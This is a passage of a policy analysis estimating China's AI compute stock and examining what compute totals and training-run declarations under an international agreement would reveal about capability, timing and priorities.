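Horinger and the VNET site together hold about 200,000 H100e, a small part of what China probably has. Analysts therefore estimate a national total by counting the chips a country obtained through each route. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria's 2026 article for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, covers four routes.

| Route | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
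|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales by Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Court cases and press investigations |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and estimates of Huawei's sales |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Reports of overseas data centres, with an allowance for unknown ones |
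| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Almost half of the legal imports, measured in H100e, are H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese companies, and Alibaba is second with about 70,000.

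Zakaria used Monte Carlo simulation for smuggled and rented chips. He gave each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, had a computer pick a random value from each range, and repeated this many times to see how the totals varied. The largest unknown among the rented chips was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through the American company Oracle.

The range for the total is close to the sums of the four lower limits (1.75 million) and the four upper limits (4.8 million). The true figure would be near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a 90% range should be narrower. But Zakaria is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten, so the wide range may be a fair allowance for mistakes in the assumptions.

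By Zakaria's figures, China's compute stock is about 1.8 million H100e, and Chinese companies can use roughly a million more outside the country. An ownership declaration limited to Chinese territory would therefore leave out more than a third of the total.

### A check from the demand side

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by Nick Corvino, estimates how many chips China would need for the AI work its companies and government agencies do. Zakaria and Corvino did not share their results until both had finished. The demand-side calculation runs as follows:

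1. Inference for chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses keeps about 237,000 H100e busy on average.
2. Chips serving these uses are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 of them.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip works about 2,336 hours a year, so China needs another 128,000.
4. The minimum is therefore about 558,000 H100e.
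5. Many other chips are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Corvino assumes that only 20% of the whole fleet is in use at any moment, and divides 558,000 by 20% to get 2.8 million.

The result matches Zakaria's almost exactly, but it depends heavily on the 20% figure. It would be 5.6 million with 10% and 1.9 million with 30%. Corvino took this range from conversations with other analysts and from figures others had proposed, and admits that the two articles may have reached the same number through errors that cancel out.

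The last step also seems to count idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes an allowance for idle time. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all China's chips in use at a given moment. On average, only about 271,000 H100e are in use, 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million, which is below the bottom of Zakaria's range. The agreement between the two articles is therefore weak support for 2.8 million, but the minimum of 558,000 is still useful because it does not depend on the 20%.

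### The official Chinese figure

China publishes its own total. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a speech on the website of the National Data Administration, the government agency for data policy, that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). The figure is hard to interpret because a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it handles, and the figure as quoted does not specify the precision.

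| If the official figure refers to | Peak speed of an H100 (petaflops) | China's total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers | 1.98 | 0.8 million |
| 16-bit numbers | 0.99 | 1.6 million |
| 32-bit numbers | 0.067 | 24 million |

Chinese officials do not always state compute at the same numerical precision. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a national target of 300 exaflops (300,000 petaflops) for 2025, stated in 32-bit operations. The new AI figure is very unlikely to be in 32-bit operations too, because it would then equal 24 million H100e, more than the 20 million that ChinaTalk cites as Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world.

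A regional figure gives some reason to prefer the 16-bit reading. Inner Mongolia's computing capacity reached 363,000 petaflops by August 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). If that figure counts 8-bit operations, it equals about 183,000 H100e, less than Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger and the VNET site alone. If it counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 367,000 H100e, which leaves room for the region's other data centres. But the site estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter, and the regional figure may include ordinary computers.

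If the 16-bit reading is right, the official total of 1.6 million H100e is close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China. It is still unclear whether officials counted smuggled chips, privately owned clusters or equipment that nobody had switched on. A declaration that listed chips by model would remove the ambiguity about units, and inspectors could check the list.

### The difference in openness

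Outsiders can study American data centres more easily than Chinese ones. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and their owners leave a long trail of documents.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Permits, company announcements, local news, satellite images | Satellite images, state media, some local government notices |
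| Power capacity | Permits and cooling equipment, sometimes figures from the operator | Mainly cooling equipment |
| Chip types and numbers | Sometimes disclosed, otherwise estimated from chip sales | Estimated from less certain sales figures, with smuggled chips a possibility |
| Future plans | Often visible in permit applications | Press leaks and occasional official statements |
| Who uses a site | Often secret | Often secret |

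Chinese analysts can read the American documents and buy the same satellite images, which cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to FAS. If both governments exchanged lists of chips and sites, the United States would probably learn more. The CIA also expected the United States to learn more from the early stages of the 1951 census plan.

A Chinese inventory would also show how well American export controls are working. If it listed many Nvidia B200s, which China cannot buy legally, American officials would learn how much smuggling they had missed and could tighten enforcement. China might leave those chips out, but inspectors who found them would then have evidence of a false declaration. The United States has no comparable secret in its inventory, since its companies can buy the same chips openly.

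China would still gain something, because American totals are also estimates. Even the ratio between the two countries is uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. If every chip in the world outside Zakaria's estimate of 2.8 million H100e for China were American, the ratio would be only about 6 to 1. If China's total left out the chips it rents abroad, the same calculation would give about 10 to 1. Exact inventories would resolve part of this uncertainty, but only if the parties also reported who was renting the chips.

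The balance could be different for use declarations. American companies publish a great deal about their buildings but often keep secret which AI developer is using them. A declaration of training runs would reveal the developer to a rival that could not learn it from permits.

### What intelligence agencies could add

The public estimates come from small teams using commercial images and published documents. Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications, recruit informants and use better sensors. Zakaria hopes the US government has a credible secret estimate of China's compute, but there is no public evidence that it does.

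A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American agencies develop the ability to find out where foreign competitors have large quantities of compute and how they use it. The methods it lists are intercepted communications, human sources, satellite images, infrared sensing, and accounting for chips as they pass through the supply chain. It compares the task with tracking nuclear material to support international inspectors.

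These methods could fill different gaps in the public estimates. Infrared images could show how much heat a building gives off, and so whether its equipment is running. An informant at a data centre could report which chips are in the racks, and intercepted messages might show who rents them. Records from factories and shipping companies could improve estimates of the national total. Heat would not distinguish training from inference or other heavy computing, so agencies would need informants or intercepted messages to learn what the chips were doing.

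IFP gives two reasons for not waiting for an agreement. Someone has to look for undeclared data centres, and governments may want an agreement before the technical verification methods are ready. By some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide are working on those methods.

A declaration would give away less if the rival's intelligence agencies had already discovered what was in it, but a government can't be sure how much they know. Chinese officials deciding whether to declare Horinger's chips would have to guess whether the CIA already had a good count. If they wrongly guessed that it didn't, they might refuse to disclose something that was no longer secret.

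### Where the uncertainty remains

**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations. One starts from alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and allows for undetected cases. The other starts from the number of dealers selling banned chips in China and how many chips each one sells. Their central estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close.

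The alleged cases total nearly 300,000 H100e, and two companies account for about nine-tenths of that. The analysts assume, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, but they allow for anything from 10% to 80%. A single new case can therefore change the estimated total substantially. When American prosecutors accused employees of the server company Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, Zakaria's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

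An even larger evasion involved chip manufacturing. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei used a Chinese proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon used to make finished chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. RAND estimates that the dies had about as much computing power as a million H100s. Many have probably since been counted as Huawei chips, but the case shows how far off an estimate can be before such a scheme is discovered.

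**Rented compute.** *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. Zakaria thinks a figure near the low end is more likely if press reports are accurate. He made this estimate before the Commerce Department tightened its limits in November 2026, which may have reduced how much China can rent. He asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served firms headquartered in China, and none would tell him. The US government could get much of this information without China's consent by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

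**Idle and faulty chips.** The supply-side count does not subtract chips that have burned out, and Nvidia would not repair a large cluster of smuggled ones. Outsiders also lack good evidence on whether Huawei's chips reach their advertised speed. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* warns that a single total gives incomplete information. The H20, for example, counts as only 0.15 H100e, but its memory is so fast that Zakaria thinks it may be better than an H100 for inference. China's engineers know how many chips are broken or idle, so an honest report on this would add more to an American estimate than a count of chips.

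**Hidden sites.** A large secret data centre would be hard to cool without visible equipment, but many small ones would be easier to miss. Fifty 10-megawatt buildings with the same mix of chips as Horinger would hold about 240,000 H100e, three times as many as Horinger. FAS notes that smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings in cities and lack the features analysts look for. A rival could look for hidden sites indirectly by comparing the number of chips a country has obtained with the number at known sites. But for China, the public estimate of smuggled chips alone has a 90% range more than a million H100e wide, so this comparison could not rule out a hidden site the size of Horinger.

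## Compute totals as a limit on capability

Suppose China declared all its AI chips and inspectors confirmed the list. American analysts would then know China's compute stock exactly, and would want to use it to estimate a capability ceiling, an upper limit on what Chinese AI could do. They would reason that a country's compute stock limits the size of its largest training run, that the size of that run limits how capable its best model can be, and that the model's capability limits how much military power the country can get from AI.

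Each step in the inference from China's total compute to the capability of its best model is partly true but allows a wide range of outcomes, so analysts can infer little about that model from the total. The total is a better guide to how many copies of a model China could run at once.

### From chips to the largest run

A country can't train a model on chips it doesn't have, so some limit exists. Analysts can estimate it by applying the formula for a training run to the whole country, with an extra term for the share of its chips that work on that run:

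run size = chips × share in one run × peak speed × utilisation × time

Take Zakaria's central estimate of 2.8 million H100e, which includes chips rented abroad. Assume that one developer gets 20% of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and achieves 40% utilisation. With an H100's peak speed rounded to 10¹⁵ operations a second, the result is:

2.8 million × 0.2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

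That is nearly 500 times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1, which appeared in January 2025, when China had fewer chips.

The 20% share is only an assumption, and it affects the answer more than the chip count does. The table gives the run size in FLOP for Zakaria's low, central and high totals.

| China's total (H100e) | 5% in one run | 20% in one run | 50% in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
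| 1.8 million | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 2.8 million | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 4.8 million | 8.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 8.3 × 10²⁷ |

Verifying the total removes the smaller of two uncertainties about run size. Uncertainty about the total changes the estimate 2.7-fold, while uncertainty about the share changes it tenfold. If inspectors confirmed a total of 2.8 million, analysts could ignore the top and bottom rows, but the largest run size in the middle row would still be ten times the smallest.

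There are good reasons to expect a single training run to use only a small share of a country's compute. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) calculated that Huawei's chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year in total, but doubted that this was enough to create a leading model. Dozens of Chinese developers were dividing the chips among themselves, many of the chips were used for inference, and large Huawei clusters had poor utilisation. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

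How the chips are distributed across sites also matters. A 20% share means 560,000 H100e working together, nearly three times the combined total that Epoch AI estimates for Horinger and the VNET site. The VNET site alone could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but data moves more slowly between sites than within one, which tends to reduce utilisation.

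A total in H100e also leaves out memory and networking, which limit what a large cluster can do. According to Epoch AI, Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. A system due at the end of 2026 will join 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Huawei can't give every pair of chips a fast connection at that scale, so traffic between distant chips may get congested. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. If utilisation were 20% instead of 40%, every figure in the table would halve.

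China's training compute seems to be well below the ceiling. Corvino's demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk put all AI training in China at about 298 million H100e-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, that is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a fifth of the single run in the example.

A cautious American planner might still assume a high share. In an emergency the Chinese government could order companies to pool their chips and let commercial services slow down, so how companies use their chips now is a poor guide to what the government could do. The planner would probably start from the 1.8 million H100e inside China, since the United States could try to cut off the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

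### From the largest run to the best model

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and capability has generally risen with it. But a developer's best model doesn't always come from its largest training run. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

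**Algorithmic efficiency.** To measure how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, researchers find successive models that reached that level with less compute and fit a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this wherever at least three models qualify. Such small samples make the estimates very uncertain.

A widely used estimate from 2024 was that the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year. Estimates published in 2025 ranged from threefold to about twentyfold. In February 2026, Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, looks at how quickly later developers can match an existing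 capability, which is the more relevant rate for a country that is behind. It gives a rate of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one combines the results for different capability levels. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that sources still disagreed by a factor of ten in October 2026.

These rates quickly outweigh any uncertainty about chips. At a tenfold annual gain, a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year from now would be equivalent to 2 × 10²⁸ at today's efficiency. At the ends of Ho's range, it would be equivalent to 4 × 10²⁷ or 10²⁹, a 25-fold difference. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that under agreements limiting training compute, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor.

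Efficiency gains may be smaller for a country with less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains to the move to the transformer design used by current language models and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger runs. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern continues at the frontier, a country limited to smaller runs can't get the full benefit of an algorithm even if it knows how it works, and chips matter more than the yearly rates suggest. But the largest experiments used only 10¹⁸ FLOP, about two billion times less than the run in the example. Ho also notes that models kept improving in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily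 than algorithms that depend on scale.

**Reinforcement learning.** After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers set it tasks with checkable answers and adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. This can greatly improve a model without training a new base model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made it by further training K3, its model from July. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the weights. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis expected the release to cut the gap between the best open and closed models on its index from 12 points to 3.

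Reinforcement learning has diminishing returns, which *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes with a curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the model's performance after C units of compute, R₀ is its starting performance, and A is the level it approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute that takes it halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how sharply performance rises. If B is 1, four times C_mid takes the model 80% of the way to A, and 16 times takes it 94%. Some choices, such as which training data to use, can raise A, while others only help the model approach A with less compute. An outsider can't determine A from the number of chips a developer has alone.

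Reinforcement learning still needs many chips. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep increasing it at the same rate for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their hardware. Most of that time has passed, and progress has not obviously slowed. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's general capability index with a score above the recent trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

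A developer can also use more compute at inference by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested this with AI agents assigned to improve another model. Some agents used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Their results improved noticeably on easier mathematics and programming tests. On the hardest test, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents put most of the extra effort into refining their original approach. In this experiment, longer inference could not make up for a weaker model on the hardest problems.

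Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute, Ho reports, though that 3% leaves out the compute used to train the original. Distillation alone doesn't take a developer beyond the model it copies. But with distillation, the limit on a lagging country's capability depends on its rival's compute as well as its own. The more Chinese developers can learn from American models, the less compute they need to come close to them.

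Sources disagree about how much Chinese companies rely on distillation. 佘 argues that Chinese models don't depend on it entirely, because K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had strengthened their defences. Moonshot says K3's progress came mainly from its own architecture. One release can't settle the question, since Moonshot could have used outputs it collected earlier and outsiders don't know how well the defences work.

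### The compute gap and the capability gap

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI expects a wider gap in new chips in 2026, with Huawei producing about 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia 23 million. If Huawei used only memory made in China, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

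The two countries' models are only months apart. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the lag was 52 days.

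The gap in cyber capabilities appears to be larger. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in October 2026. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found the earlier GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months it had measured for older open models.

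| Comparison | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General capability of the best open models | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

These figures probably understate the American lead. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a government might have access to those. Models also tend to score better on tests their developers can see. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

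A large compute gap and a short delay are compatible, because progress has been so fast. Researchers multiply training compute by efficiency to get "effective compute". If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, effective compute at the frontier grows 50-fold. A follower with one-seventh of the leader's compute is then behind by the time it takes the leader's effective compute to grow sevenfold:

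lag = log 7.2 ÷ log 50 ≈ 0.5 years

If efficiency improved threefold a year, the lag would be almost nine months, and if it improved 60-fold, about four months. The calculation assumes that good ideas spread immediately and that both countries put the same share of their compute into their largest run. Neither assumption is exactly true, but the results are close to the measured lags. The measured lags in general capability are at or slightly below the bottom of this range, which could be explained by distillation or by the division of American compute among several competing companies. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, was nevertheless surprised that the difference in compute had not widened the gap in capability.

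The same formula implies that the United States would learn little about China's best model from a better chip count. If inspectors found that China had only half as much compute as analysts thought, the predicted lag would rise from about six months to eight. Test scores already measure the lag directly, at least for released models.

The ratio of chips would matter more if progress slowed. If effective compute grew only fivefold a year, the same sevenfold gap would put the follower about 15 months behind. An agreement that slowed AI development could therefore make each side's compute total a better guide to its position.

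### From the best model to military power

A country with the second-best model may still have one that is good enough for a particular military task. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but had not yet reached users. At the time, the model was six to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. It failed against Chrome, so a stronger model might still have a real advantage. CAISI, a US government testing centre, also judged GLM-5.3's predecessor "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

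A country can also use a model it did not train. American agencies can download Kimi and GLM, and spies could steal the weights of a closed model. In either case, the country's training compute does not limit the best model it can use, though it still needs enough chips to run the model.

### How many copies a country can run

Inference capacity sets a second ceiling, on how much work a country can get from its models at one time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows how to estimate it. The authors imagined running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, on the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The calculation works as follows:

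1. The model reads the request. The chips can process all of the text in parallel, so the limit is usually how fast they do arithmetic.
2. The model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token the chips must fetch the weights and a record of the conversation from memory, so the limit is usually memory speed.
3. The operator serves many users together, which spreads the cost of fetching the weights. While the chips wait for memory, they can start reading the next requests.
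4. Real systems fall short of their peak speeds. To match 111 real test runs, the authors assumed that chips achieved 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed.

The chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second when each request was 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million when it was 128,000, as in a long programming task. If each user needs at least 35 tokens a second, the chips could run about 570 million copies of the model on short requests or 14 million on long ones.

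These chips provided about 40% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 8 million H100e. If China's 2.8 million H100e performed equally well and were all used for this one model, they could run about 200 million copies of it on short requests or 5 million on long ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three times as many weights, so the same chips would probably run fewer copies of it.

The compute total is a better guide to how many copies of a model a country could run than to how good its best model is, because inference is easy to divide. A copy doesn't need a giant cluster, so small sites, older chips and Huawei hardware that is awkward for training all add to the number of copies. In a crisis, a government could also move chips from commercial to military work much faster than it could complete a training run.

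An American analyst can measure most of the other quantities without China's help. Anyone with suitable chips can download an open Chinese model and count how many tokens each chip produces. An ownership declaration would supply the missing figure, the number of chips China has. Comparing the two countries is even simpler, because if both ran similar models on similar tasks, a country with seven times the other's inference capacity could run seven times as many copies, however quickly algorithms improved.

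A total in H100e is an imperfect measure of inference capacity. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

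China's H20s show how large the error could be. Its roughly 1.5 million H20s count as only 225,000 H100e, or 8% of Zakaria's total for China. If each H20 were as good as an H100 for inference, which Zakaria thinks possible, China's total for inference would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million H100e. A declaration that listed chips by model would let the United States make this correction.

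The limit also rises every year, even if a country buys no more chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Part of the fall came from better hardware and market forces, so a fixed stock of chips would gain less.

More copies can't always replace a better model. Tadepalli illustrates this with AI research, where the standard economic model implies that enough first-year students could outperform a leading scientist. In Tadepalli's alternative, research consists of many tasks that all need doing, and AI can do only some of them. Total research output is:

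R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is the number of human researchers, X is the amount of AI labour in the same units, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. σ measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The formula gives these results, as multiples of what the humans could do alone:

| | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
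|---|---|---|
| AI labour is 10 times human labour | 4.3 | 11 |
| AI labour is 100 times human labour | 5.5 | 68 |

Ten times as many copies of the weaker AI raise output by only about a quarter, because the tasks that need humans limit the total, while the same increase with the stronger AI raises output sixfold. A large chip stock is therefore much more useful to a country that also has a very capable model. Coordination could reduce the benefit further. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that even millions of virtual researchers would have to divide up their work and recombine the results.

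Some work splits easily into independent pieces. A country searching thousands of programs for security flaws could give each program to a separate copy of a model. With twice as many chips, it could search about twice as many programs in the same time.

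## Training-run declarations as evidence of timing and priorities

A rival that knows what chips a country has still has to guess what the country is doing with them. The rival can learn this from a use declaration and, if the agreement requires advance notice, can also learn what the country is about to do.

Suppose a developer declares that on 1 January it will begin a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on 500,000 H100e. At 40% utilisation the cluster performs 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, and ends in mid-October. Anyone with these figures can calculate the end date, even if the developer doesn't declare it. On two million H100e the same run takes about 72 days and ends in mid-March.

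A rival that had to guess the utilisation would be less certain of the end date. At 50% the first run would take about 230 days and at 30% about 385, so it could end at any time from August to the following January. If the form also includes the planned duration, the rival doesn't have to guess. It can also work out the utilisation the developer expects, which is a good measure of how well the developer's engineers can run a large cluster.

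Developers usually do reinforcement learning and testing after a large training run, so the model is released some time after the run ends. They can also improve a model they have already released. A rival that tracked only the large runs behind new base models could have predicted Moonshot's Kimi K3 and still missed K3.1 Pro, which came from further training of K3.

### What each field gives away

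| Field | What a rival could infer | Why the inference could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planned FLOP | How ambitious the next model is, compared with earlier ones | A smaller run can produce a better model, as GPT-5 did |
| Start date and duration | When the main part of training will end | Runs overrun, fail and restart |
| Chips and site | What share of the country's compute the project gets, and whose project it is | The site's owner may rent it to someone else |
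| Actual FLOP and dates | Whether the hardware and the method worked | A developer may stop early because the model is already good enough |
| Updates | Whether chips are moving into or out of training | Companies also move chips for commercial reasons |

The share of available compute that one project receives is the clearest evidence of priorities. The 500,000 H100e in the example are about 18% of the compute that Zakaria estimates Chinese companies can use. A run using two million H100e would take 71% of that total and exceed the 1.8 million H100e that he estimates are inside China. If China declared a run of that size, American analysts would probably conclude that the government had ordered companies to pool their chips.

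Daley expects monitors checking a run to learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, and which facilities support national-security work. Some of these inferences need more than the fields in the table. A bare declaration wouldn't identify a military project, for example, but a large run at a site with no known commercial customer would attract attention.

### What a series of declarations shows

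A single declaration describes a plan, but several in a row show how the work is going. Imagine a laboratory that files the following reports on its 500,000 H100e:

1. In January it completes a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days, as planned.
2. On 1 March it begins a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It stops after 70 days and reports that it used 1.2 × 10²⁷.
3. On 1 June it begins another run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

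A rival has to combine reports to work out what happened. The January run was probably a trial of the design at about a twelfth of full size. The March run apparently failed, and the laboratory took about three weeks to find the fault and start again. Its next model is now due in mid-March of the following year instead of mid-December.

A rival could be wrong about why the run stopped. The laboratory might have found a better method in May and abandoned a run that was going well, but the new end date would still be correct.

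Hardware problems leave a different pattern. If a run planned for 290 days took 340 and used the planned amount of compute, average utilisation was about 34% instead of 40%. Chips may have failed or arrived late. One such overrun means little, but if every large run on Huawei chips overran and large runs on Nvidia chips didn't, American officials would have good evidence about the quality of China's domestic hardware. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei chips, which outsiders learned about from the press, would have appeared in a register as one or more unfinished runs.

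Daley also warns that a sequence of aggregate reports may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem among research institutions that share instruments and computers. Even when they seal every data set and model, the timing of their computing jobs and the power the machines draw can reveal their research strategy. Eavesdroppers there may be using the same machines and can measure timing very finely. A government reading declarations would see only the dates of runs above the threshold, so it would learn the rhythm of a laboratory's major projects but not of its daily experiments, unless the threshold was low.

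It is harder for a rival to see how a developer divides compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, comes first and usually takes longest, so a long run followed by several shorter ones at the same site would suggest pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. But if the agreement counted each stage as a separate run, the shorter runs might fall below the reporting threshold. If it required developers to add the stages together, the rival would see only the total.

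The remaining capacity is split among inference, small experiments and idle time. Power readings could help separate these uses. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) notes that readings taken from chip sensors once a second can reliably detect language-model training if the operator isn't disguising it. Reinforcement learning would be difficult to distinguish from inference, because the model has to run inference to attempt each task before the attempt can be scored.

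### Combining declarations with other evidence

Negotiators might try to hide a run's end date by having each party declare only its size, site and start date, leaving out chip numbers and duration. A rival could still roughly estimate the end date by combining the declaration with an estimate of the site's power from satellite images, which is usually accurate to within Epoch AI's factor of 1.4. For a 290-day run, an error of that size would put the estimated duration between about 205 and 405 days, with some further uncertainty about the type of chip.

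Daley warns that hiring, publications, power use and supply-chain movements could sharpen the estimate in the same way. Nuclear inspectors already routinely combine official reports with public sources. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) systematically collects and analyses scientific literature to help it check that countries are not diverting nuclear material, and proposes doing the same for AI.

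*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) offers a way to measure this kind of leak. Let Q be a fact that the verifier has not been asked to check, M the messages the verifier sees, and X what the task itself already told it. The disclosure is:

Ψ = I(Q; M | X)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between Q and M given X, which is the average amount by which the messages reduce uncertainty about Q. It is zero if the verifier can learn nothing new about Q from the messages. It also includes information that the verifier could extract but hasn't noticed yet.

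For example, let Q be the month in which a run will end, and suppose a rival thinks all 12 months are equally likely. The rival's uncertainty about Q is then log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits.

| What the rival sees | Months still possible | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| A declaration that the run ends in the third quarter | July to September | 2 bits |
| Images showing that the building opened too late for an end before September | September to December | 1.6 bits |
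| Both | September | 3.6 bits |

An agreement's designers could measure the 2 bits of information in their own declaration form and decide that a three-month window was vague enough, but they could not control the images. Daley argues more generally that cooperative safeguards cannot limit what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

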